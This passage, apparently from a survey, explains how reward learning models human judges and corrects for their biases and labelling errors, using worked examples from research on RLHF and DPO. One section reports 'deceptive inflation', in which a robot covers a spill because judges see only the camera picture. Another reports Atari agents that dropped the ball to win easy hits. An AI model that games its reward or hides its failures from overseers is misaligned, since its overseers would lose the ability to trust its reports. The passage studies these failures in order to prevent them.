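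The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person follows the assumed model except for a tall, very narrow spike of probability at each observed action. The spikes are too narrow to change the divergence much, but they make the observed actions the person's most likely ones under a reward that the learner would never infer from them. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, because someone who often turns the wheel by exactly 20 degrees will also sometimes turn it by 20.1.

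The encouraging result rules such spikes out. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̂ the learner's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{true}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{assumed}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side averages the divergence over the states the person visits. Halving this average halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

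The result requires both the person's behaviour and the model to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The probability can rise to a single peak and then fall, but it can't fall and then recover. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't turn them towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail even on a grid of nine squares. Moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, and some other move is best in between, so the probability of moving up falls and then recovers as θ increases.

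They then tested whether the reassuring pattern holds for plausible biases. In three gridworlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a distant one of 3, with lava along the way. Some underestimated the chance of slipping into the lava, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from how simulated people steered. Some misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In every case, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward.

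The last test used games played by ten real people, who tended to crash before reaching pads off to one side because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true person. As they moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. The intermediate models were mixtures of the starting point and the right answer, so real research is unlikely to progress as smoothly. A psychologist who adds a plausible but wrong bias to a model may increase its divergence from how people actually behave.

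The theorem also assumes that, once the learner has the right model, exactly one reward fits the person's behaviour best, so it doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, which is about how anyone could find that model.

### From demonstrations to judgements

Both papers study people performing a task, but judges also make choices, so part of the mathematics carries over. Chan and colleagues prove that a noisily rational person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one. The same is true of comparisons, since a judge who always picks the better clip reveals only which one is better, but one who picks it 78 per cent of the time also reveals how much better it is. The spikes in the discouraging theorem don't carry over directly, because hiding them requires a continuous range of actions and a judge has only two buttons.

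A roughly correct model of the judge can bring the learner close to the true reward, as with the impatient judge from the first section, whose discount factor is 0.7. The true penalty for the rug is 3. A learner that assumes a patient judge with a factor of 0.9 infers 1.14, while one that assumes an impatient judge with a factor of 0.75 infers 2.71. If the penalty could be anything from 1 to 3, c is about 0.066, and the bound limits the second learner's error to 0.55. The limit for the first learner is 3.5, which is more than the whole range, so the bound is informative only for a model that is already close.

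Biased judgements may reveal less than the driver's swerve did. The driver's bias was informative because its effect depended on what the driver wanted. If a judge favours longer answers whatever their goals, that bias reveals nothing about what they want, and a learner can at best subtract its effect.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Some models of the judge change the assumption about what people look at when they compare two clips, rather than adding a bias. The usual formula adds up the rewards inside each clip. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and a judge compares two two-step clips, one where it walks towards the goal and one where it walks away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either, although most people would prefer the first.

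Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret}=V^{*}(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where V* is the return from a state under the best policy. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to make up for them, which is also the figure in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). With negative regret in place of the summed reward, the logistic formula predicts that the judge will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time. COACH likewise measures an action against a baseline, but its baseline is the agent's usual behaviour.

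When results depend on luck, regret measures how good a decision was, regardless of the outcome. For example, a judge might compare a safe option worth 0 with a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A judge who compares outcomes without error will rank winning first, the safe option second and losing third, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so a learner can't tell from these judgements whether to gamble. A judge who looks at regret approves of the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and disapproves when the prize is 9, even if it wins. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes fail to.

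To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and paid 1 or 2 per move depending on the road. The volunteers then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

| Formula | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
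|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a probability. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, but neither formula predicted them well. Knox and colleagues also trained reward models on the comparisons. With fewer than about 100 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than summed reward did, and with 180 or more, both formulas always led to it. The researchers had collected some of these comparisons solely to help the summed-reward formula, which produced worse than random driving without them.

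The regret formula has two main drawbacks. The learner has to work out the best policy for each reward it considers, which takes a lot of computation, and Knox and colleagues could only approximate it. The formula also assumes that judges can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately made their game hard to play perfectly, and regret still predicted better, but someone judging a chess move far above their own level would probably do less well.

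The experiment makes it possible to check a model of the judge, because the researchers knew the reward the volunteers had learned. Outside such an experiment nobody knows the reward, so it takes some faith to assume that people judge by their own wishes the way they judge by a table of prices.

### Training judges to fit the formula

If people don't judge as the formula assumes, researchers can also try to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They displayed the summed reward or the regret next to each clip, taught people to calculate one of the two, or only reworded the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by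 regret.

| Change | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No reliable change |

Showing people the number requires already knowing the reward, so only training and rewording could work in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted people. The untrained group was also fairly close to regret from the start, which left less room for improvement. The groups in the last three rows were small. Rewording can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people towards regret instead.

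Closer agreement with a formula also doesn't guarantee a better reward. People trained to judge by summed reward in the same game matched that formula more closely than untrained people did, but the rewards learned from their judgements were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed reward leaves out. They stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could distinguish between these changes because they had supplied the preferences. A developer who trains people to judge essays or medical advice can't, and may end up changing their preferences.

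### What the judge didn't see

Judges also go wrong because they don't know what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a judge who sees only part of an agent's behaviour and forms beliefs about the rest. The judge is noisily rational, but compares the clips by the returns they expect given what they observed, o:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid o_A]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid o_B]\big)\Big)$$

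Suppose a robot can either mop up a spill, which is worth 5, or slide a rug over it, which is worth 0. The floor looks clean in video clips of both, and the judge believes that 90% of clean-looking floors are clean, so the judge values each clip at 4.5. A reward model that is trained on the complete record to fit these judgements will learn that covering a spill is as good as mopping it up, and the robot will choose whichever is quicker. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If the judge is suspicious, the robot might instead waste time mopping a clean floor in front of the camera, an example of what they call overjustification. They prove that, under certain conditions, standard training is guaranteed to produce one or both.

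*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simple partial remedy. If the judge saw only the camera's picture, and the learner can't interpret that picture any better than the judge, the reward model should be trained on the picture alone. The rest of the method stays the same. The reward model may then learn that the judge values a clean floor and, when later given the complete record, give the robot a lower score for the hidden spill. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility.

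In more complicated cases, the learner needs an explicit model of what judges believe, and even with a correct model, several reward functions can fit the judgements. For example, if a judge never discovers a covered spill, their judgements don't reveal how much they would mind it. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* offers a way to use a less precise model, and tentatively proposes obtaining one from the internal representations of large pretrained models.

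A judge's beliefs are easier to check than other things one might model about the judge. Researchers can ask judges what they think happened and compare the answers with the record, without having to decide which preferences are rational. Checking is harder when the judge is mistaken about something that no record settles, such as whether a legal argument is sound.

### Trusting some comparisons more than others

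Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model of the judge has to be personal, contextual and dynamic, because people differ in personality and expertise, behave differently in different settings and change over time. They concede that such models would make learning harder, and that no discipline yet describes people at a useful level of detail, since neuroscience is too fine-grained and psychology is usually too broad.

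A simpler approach keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and lets the rationality parameter β vary. A comparison with a low β has little influence on the reward. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the formula according to how well a judge's answer should match the judge's true preferences. They blame unreliable answers for reward models that favour length and agreement with the user over factual accuracy. In a setting where judges were likely to be unreliable, the adjustment produced reward models that gave more weight to accuracy.

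Horter and colleagues object that this line of work estimates reliability from the question, for example from its difficulty or the time people spend on it, so tricky questions lose influence even when the judge answers them well. Their own method uses the chosen answer. Their example is the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues want to keep the judgements of people who avoid this mistake, because those judgements are valuable.

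They ask a language model for the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and set

$$\beta=\sigma\big(30\,(0.4-D)\big)$$

An answer with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula in effect keeps the first answer and discards the second. The values 30 and 0.4 come from a search on examples with known answers.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues simulated judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these preferences, and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so 67.6 per cent of the time with a varying β and about 1.7 per cent of the time with a fixed β. No fixed value could have helped, because changing a fixed β only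 rescales the reward.

The improvement depends on how accurately the language model detects bias. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that this detector identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55 per cent. Overall, the detector was right about 82 per cent of the time and the simulated judges 25 per cent, so most of the correct information came from the detector. The experiment shows that a good detector can compensate for very bad judgements, but one could also have dropped the judges and trained on the detector's choices.

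It is also unclear who should decide what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but reply that they intervene only where decades of experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but weaker for a preference for immediate pleasure or a reluctance to take risks, which one person may call a bias and another a value. The method also needed correct answers to choose its settings and to recalibrate the detector where it had the direction of a bias backwards, and developers have no such answers for judgements of taste.

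### What response times add

The time a judge takes to answer is also evidence about their preferences. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options builds up until it reaches a threshold. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a quantity starts at 0 and moves at random, with a steady drift equal to the difference in reward, d. The judge picks A when the quantity reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. A large difference makes the drift fast, so the judge answers quickly.

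If one ignores the times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out for a closely related version. The average time adds information about the size of the gap. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}]=\tanh\frac{d}{2}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}]=\frac{1}{2d}\tanh\frac{d}{2}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time}]}=2d$$

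Response times help most when the choice is easy. With a gap of 5 the judge picks A 99.3 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 10 almost always, so it would take hundreds of comparisons to tell the two gaps apart from choices alone. The average response time, however, falls by half, from 0.099 to 0.050 in the model's units. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses response times in a model that adapts to a new judge from a few examples, without retraining. It proves that choices alone aren't enough for this to work with every judge, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

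*ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses response times to learn the strength of preferences, cautions that the relationship between response time and preference strength is complex. A slow answer may mean that the person likes the options about equally, but it may also mean that the options take a long time to read or that the person was interrupted. Quick answers are ambiguous too. Horter and colleagues describe cognitive biases as a drawback of the shortcuts that let people decide fast, and note that people are more prone to these biases under time pressure. Under the drift-diffusion model, someone who instantly judges that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller would have a strong preference for the wrong answer.

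## Correcting for random mistakes

A developer who doubts that anyone can write down a judge's biases can still estimate how often judges press the wrong button. Methods based on this idea assume that each recorded judgement, or label, is the answer the judge meant to give, except that some labels are reversed. They include a rate of reversal but few or no assumptions about its causes. In the simplest version, every label is equally likely to be reversed. In others, the likelihood depends on the example or the judge, so the method begins to resemble a model of the judge.

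### A constant error rate

Christiano and colleagues use the simplest correction of this kind, assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random (see the first section), and found in early experiments that it helped. The probability of a label is then 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, where Δ is the reward of the option the judge picked minus the reward of the other. Since a random answer is right half the time, this is the same as assuming that 5 per cent of labels are reversed.

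The adjustment matters most when a label contradicts the reward model. Suppose the model scores A above B, but B is labelled as better. The table gives the loss for this label and its pull, which is the size of the gradient that moves the two rewards towards the label.

| Gap in favour of A | Loss, plain formula | Loss, 10% random answers | Pull, plain formula | Pull, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
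| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Under the plain formula, a mistaken label on an obvious pair affects the reward model more than almost any other label in the data. With the adjustment, the loss can't exceed 3.0, and the mistaken label has practically no effect when the model's scores for the pair are 8 points apart. The adjustment also weakens correct labels when the model is badly wrong. If the model scores a disaster 8 points above a success, a judge who picks the success will hardly change those scores, so other comparisons have to correct the error.

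*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) includes an early attempt to measure the harm that mistakes do. Its agents learned nine games from an expert's recorded play and up to 6,800 comparisons, made by contractors who got 5 to 10 per cent of them wrong. To isolate the effect of mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the contractors with a program that judged clips by the game score and gave wrong answers at various rates. At the contractors' rates, mistakes made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that few comparisons are informative. The reward model already allowed for 10 per cent random answers, so the study doesn't show how much this allowance reduced the harm.

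Random mistakes explained only part of the difference between people and the program. Agents trained by people did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where the judges departed from the game score in ways that a constant error rate cannot describe. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive.

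Language models may be less tolerant of mistakes than those agents were. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a 10 per cent increase in reversed labels can lower a model's win rate by 30 per cent.

### What uniform flips do to the rewards

Suppose that every label has the same chance ε of coming out reversed, and that a judge would prefer A to B with probability p. In the data, A then wins with probability

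$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

At ε = 0.2, a true preference of 90 per cent appears as 74 per cent, and one of 60 per cent appears as 56 per cent. The better option still wins most of its comparisons as long as ε is below one half, so flips shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their order. The Bradley-Terry model turns 90 per cent into a gap of 2.20, but 74 per cent into only 1.05. Wide gaps shrink the most, because no option can win more than 80 per cent of the time, which caps every measured gap at 1.39.

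With enough data, a learner that only has to pick the best of several responses can ignore all this, but one that averages over uncertain outcomes can't. For example, a gamble might succeed four times in five. Success is worth 1 more than playing safe and failure is worth 8 less, so the gamble loses 0.8 on average. If a judge compares each outcome with the safe option and one label in five is reversed, the fitted rewards are about 0.57 for success and −1.39 for failure. The gamble now seems to gain 0.18 on average, so the agent takes it.

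### A loss that cancels the flips

One remedy is to include ε in the choice formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with their fixed rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) instead corrects the loss so that its average over possible flips equals the loss on the true label.

Call the loss on the true label L₊ and the loss on its reverse L₋. The learner doesn't know which is which. It can calculate the loss for the label it observed and the loss for the opposite label, and combine them with weights a and b. The observed label is the true one with probability 1 − ε, so the average of the combination is

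$$(1-\varepsilon)\,(aL_+ + bL_-)+\varepsilon\,(aL_- + bL_+)$$

For this to equal L₊, the terms in L₊ must add up to 1 and those in L₋ must cancel:

$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1 \qquad \varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b=0$$

Solving these two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε). The corrected loss is therefore

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{observed})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

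Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model scores the truly better response 1 point higher. The loss is 0.313 on the true label and 1.313 on its reverse. If the observed label is true, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6 = −0.02. If it is reversed, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313)/0.6 = 1.65. The average, 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, is 0.313, the same as without any flips. The uncorrected loss would average 0.513.

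Many developers use a similar-looking method called label smoothing, which adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it. The change of sign reverses the effect. For a true preference of 90 per cent and ε = 0.2, the losses are lowest at these gaps:

| Loss | Gap in reward |
|---|---|
| Plain loss, no flips | 2.20 |
| Plain loss, flipped labels | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing, flipped labels | 0.59 |
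| ε in the choice formula, flipped labels | 2.20 |
| Corrected loss, flipped labels | 2.20 |

Label smoothing stops the model from becoming too confident, but shrinks the gap a second time. Putting ε in the choice formula leaves the lowest point of the average loss in the right place, as the table shows. Chowdhury and colleagues object that it also distorts the loss, and it does change the average value. Xu and colleagues prove that the lowest point is still in the right place when flip rates vary from one example to the next.

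The corrected loss is right only on average and can behave badly on single labels. The gradient of the uncorrected loss shrinks towards zero as the model comes to agree with a label. The correction adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient's size (a third at ε = 0.2), so the gradient never reaches zero. If a pair of responses is unlike anything else in the data, nothing stops the model from widening the gap between their rewards indefinitely. Where the data contain many similar pairs, the reversed labels among them counteract this.

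### Near one half, and wrong guesses

As ε approaches one half, the divisor 1 − 2ε approaches zero, so small differences between labels produce large differences in loss. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the learner's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with learning from labels without flips, it needs about 3 times as many at ε = 0.2, 25 times as many at 0.4 and 100 times as many at 0.45. At one half the labels are random, and no number of them is enough. The proof covers models in which only the last layer is trained, on responses varied enough to show the effect of every feature.

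The learner also has to know ε. Suppose the true rate is 0.2, so that a 90 per cent preference appears in the data as 74 per cent. A learner that assumes another rate will recover a different preference:

| Assumed flip rate | Recovered preference | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.26 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

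Underestimating the flip rate is safer than overestimating it, because an underestimate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, while an overestimate exaggerates the gap. At an assumed rate of 0.26 or above, no finite gap fits the data. The labels for a single pair can't show which rate is right, because a 74 per cent majority could come from a 90 per cent preference with some labels flipped or from a 74 per cent preference with none flipped.

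Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the learner knows ε, and in practice they tune it. Their main test used artificial noise. A small language model, GPT-2 large, learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone from 10,000 comparisons. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and they reversed 40 per cent of them. The final scores, on a scale that the classifier also supplied, were:

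| Method | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain loss, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected loss, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These were ideal conditions for the correction. The flips were uniform by construction, and Chowdhury and colleagues had dropped all pairs with similar scores, so nearly every comparison had a clear right answer.

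They also used human comparisons of chatbot replies, published by Anthropic, without adding any flips. Nobody knows the error rate in these comparisons, so they tried four values, of which 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 as the chatbot and GPT-4 as the evaluator, the corrected loss raised the win rate by 51.2 per cent over the starting model, compared with 45.8 per cent for plain DPO and 39.2 per cent for label smoothing. This advantage is smaller than in the test with added flips.

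### Flip rates that depend on the example

People are more likely to slip on some comparisons than on others. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the constant ε with a rate for each example, which a logistic regression predicts from three kinds of feature:

- the length of the two responses, because long texts are tiring to compare;
- how improbable the language model finds the wording, because improbable sentences tend to be hard for people to understand;
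- the rewards that the model currently gives the two responses, including the gap between them.

The regression gives a pair the same flip rate whichever response the judge chose. This rate then goes into the choice formula, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 27 per cent. Training then moves the rewards towards the judge's choice with a strength of 0.73 at a flip rate of 0, 0.33 at 0.2, and 0 at 0.5. At a flip rate of 0.8 the strength is −0.18, so training moves the rewards away from the judge's choice.

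By this point the noise model has become a simple model of the judge. It assumes that people make mistakes because reading is hard work, and it can override their judgements on a whole class of examples. It also has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The formula gives the same predictions if we replace p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε, so we can't tell from the labels whether a judge is usually right or wants the opposite and is usually wrong.

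Xu and colleagues resolve this by training the language model first. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the language model learns from the labels for a while before the flip model learns from its predictions. Training then alternates between the two. In a test with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent with this initial phase and 77 to 85 per cent without it. The method therefore assumes that most labels are right.

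In the main experiments Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40 per cent of the labels in two public datasets and measured how often the trained model preferred the right response in clean test pairs. The results for Pythia, a model with a billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback dataset were:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
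| Corrected loss, constant ε | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flip rate for each example | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

When 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, assuming a constant flip rate did worse than making no correction. The flips hardly affected the example-dependent method, but they were artificial and suited it. Xu and colleagues generated them with another logistic model on the same kinds of feature and reversed every label whose flip probability was above 0.8. All the reversed pairs therefore lay on one side of a straight boundary, which a logistic regression is good at finding. The researchers made the task harder by letting the learner see only the lengths, but length closely tracked the flip rate. People's mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern. Without added flips, accuracy was five points higher than with DPO, but the share of the model's responses that an AI evaluator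 preferred did not improve.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots and a wider range of error patterns. In one pattern, the judge confuses clips that look alike, and in another, the judge errs on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. The study had no human judges, but one experiment, in which the task was to balance a pole on a cart, used language models that can interpret images as judges. The smallest model got 46 per cent of its comparisons wrong, yet the agent learned reasonably well from them, scoring −201. When the same share of judgements was flipped at random, the agent failed, scoring −2,237.

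Most of the model's mistakes were about nearly identical images, where picking the wrong one does little harm. An error rate is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know which comparisons were wrong. A larger model was wrong only 7 per cent of the time but did worse than random flips at the same rate, although Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

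Some judges are more careful than others, and a learner can try to find out which. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns each judge a reliability η, the probability that the judge's label matches the one an error-free judge would give. This is the uniform flip model with a separate flip rate, ε = 1 − η, for each judge. The idea of estimating such rates together with the right answers goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979).

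The learner doesn't know the right answers or the reliabilities, so it alternates between them. If the language model currently gives a label probability p, and the judge has reliability η, then the probability that the label is correct is

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The learner calculates this weight for every label, trains the language model to predict each label with probability w instead of certainty, and sets each judge's reliability to the average weight of their labels. Suppose two judges have given three labels each, and both start with a reliability of 0.9:

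| | p for each label | w for each label | New reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge 2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.93, 0.69, 0.32 | 0.65 |

A reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 9. Judge 2's middle label has a probability of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4, which become 9 to 4, giving a weight of 0.69. In the next round, a label with p = 0.20 would get a weight of 0.87 from Judge 1 but only 0.32 from Judge 2. The pull of a label is w − p, so Judge 2's last label has a pull of 0.27 in the first round, compared with 0.95 under the plain loss. When a judge's reliability is above one half, w is larger than p, so even a very doubtful label pulls weakly in its own direction. In practice, Cao and colleagues process the data in small batches and move the reliabilities only a tenth of the way toward their new values each time.

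They prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the language model's probabilities are already correct. A real model's probabilities are not, but in tests with artificial noise the estimates stayed close to the true values. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat the wrong labels as reliable.

The main results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers and corrects for their length:

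| Data | Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, judges not identified | Plain DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| | Label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| | Corrected loss, constant ε | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| | Estimated reliability | 35.5% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, 227 human judges | Plain DPO | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| | Estimated reliability | 31.8% | 41.1% |

The corrected loss did no better than plain DPO here, unlike in the experiments that introduced it. The biggest improvement, 7 points for Mistral, came from data that don't record who judged what. Cao and colleagues treated all these labels as if one judge had produced them, so the gain can't have come from telling careful judges from careless ones. The gain also shrank to 2 or 3 points, with a win rate of about 31 per cent, when the starting reliability was 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9. The MultiPref results are better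 evidence for the idea, since the judges were real people and no one had added noise.

The learner can estimate how often each judge errs, as a single number, without modelling how the judge reasons. But it does this by comparing the judge's labels with its own predictions, which it learned from everyone's labels. It therefore can't distinguish a judge who wants something different from the majority from one who isn't paying attention, and it gives both less influence.

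In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues present RGPO, a method that uses disagreement among the judges of a pair. It estimates how reliable each judge is, infers the most plausible true label, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which judges agree. They report better results than widely used methods on alignment benchmarks. Relying on consensus is sensible for questions with one right answer, but on matters of taste a divided vote may accurately reflect what people want.

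### Filtering out suspect labels

The methods so far keep every label and adjust its influence. A cruder approach is to remove the ones that look wrong. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, do this for simulated robots. They too rely on networks learning general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label that the reward model still finds improbable is probably a mistake. Each time the reward model learns, it sorts the labels by −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the label:

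1. It learns from labels below a lower threshold as they are.
2. It reverses labels above 6.9, to which it gives a probability of less than one in a thousand, and learns from the reversed version.
3. It ignores the rest for now, though it may accept them later.

The lower threshold is −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs, where ρ is the largest loss among the labels the method accepted as reliable last time, s is the spread of −ln p across the data, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the threshold falls from 1.84 to 1.24, so the method at first accepts labels with a probability above 16 per cent and by the end accepts only those above 29 per cent. Cheng and colleagues accept more labels early on because a robot that is still learning keeps reaching unfamiliar situations, where the reward model is often wrong and the label right.

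RIME depends heavily on the reward model's early predictions, so it trains the model before any judgements arrive. The robot explores while the model learns to predict a bonus for visiting unusual states. In experiments on six tasks, such as walking and handling objects, a program compared clips by their true reward and reversed a fixed share of its answers. The paper reports that RIME clearly outperformed earlier methods under these conditions.

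Li and colleagues then tested RIME on mistakes that follow a pattern. These are the average scores of a running robot called HalfCheetah:

| Which labels come out reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs that are similar and uncertain | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

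The filter fails on uncertain pairs because, when the reward model gives both clips about the same reward, −ln p is about 0.69 for either label. A reversed label therefore passes the threshold as easily as a correct one, and the reward model has the most to learn from these pairs. The pattern differed between robots, and a two-legged walker did better with 30 per cent errors on uncertain pairs than with 30 per cent at random. Scores also varied a good deal between the five runs behind each average.

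Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three algorithms that do not detect mistakes. RIME failed to come first in 94 per cent of the cases they tried on HalfCheetah, and in 63 and 56 per cent of those on the other two robots.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, filter labels by comparing each one with the labels of similar examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on ratings of single responses. It pairs the ratings in the data with the reward model's predictions and gives each pair a penalty, which grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses and with the gap between rating and prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty.

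Suppose three nearly identical answers have ratings of 5, 5 and 1, and the reward model predicts about 4.7 for each. The rating of 1 is a poor match for these predictions, and also for a low prediction on an unrelated answer. If every rating must be paired with a prediction, the reward model can reduce the mismatch only by lowering its predictions for all three answers. SelectiveRM has to pair only a fraction κ of the data, so it can leave out the rating of 1. In an artificial example, it excluded all the wrong labels once κ had fallen to 0.6. Pan and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods on a range of benchmarks.

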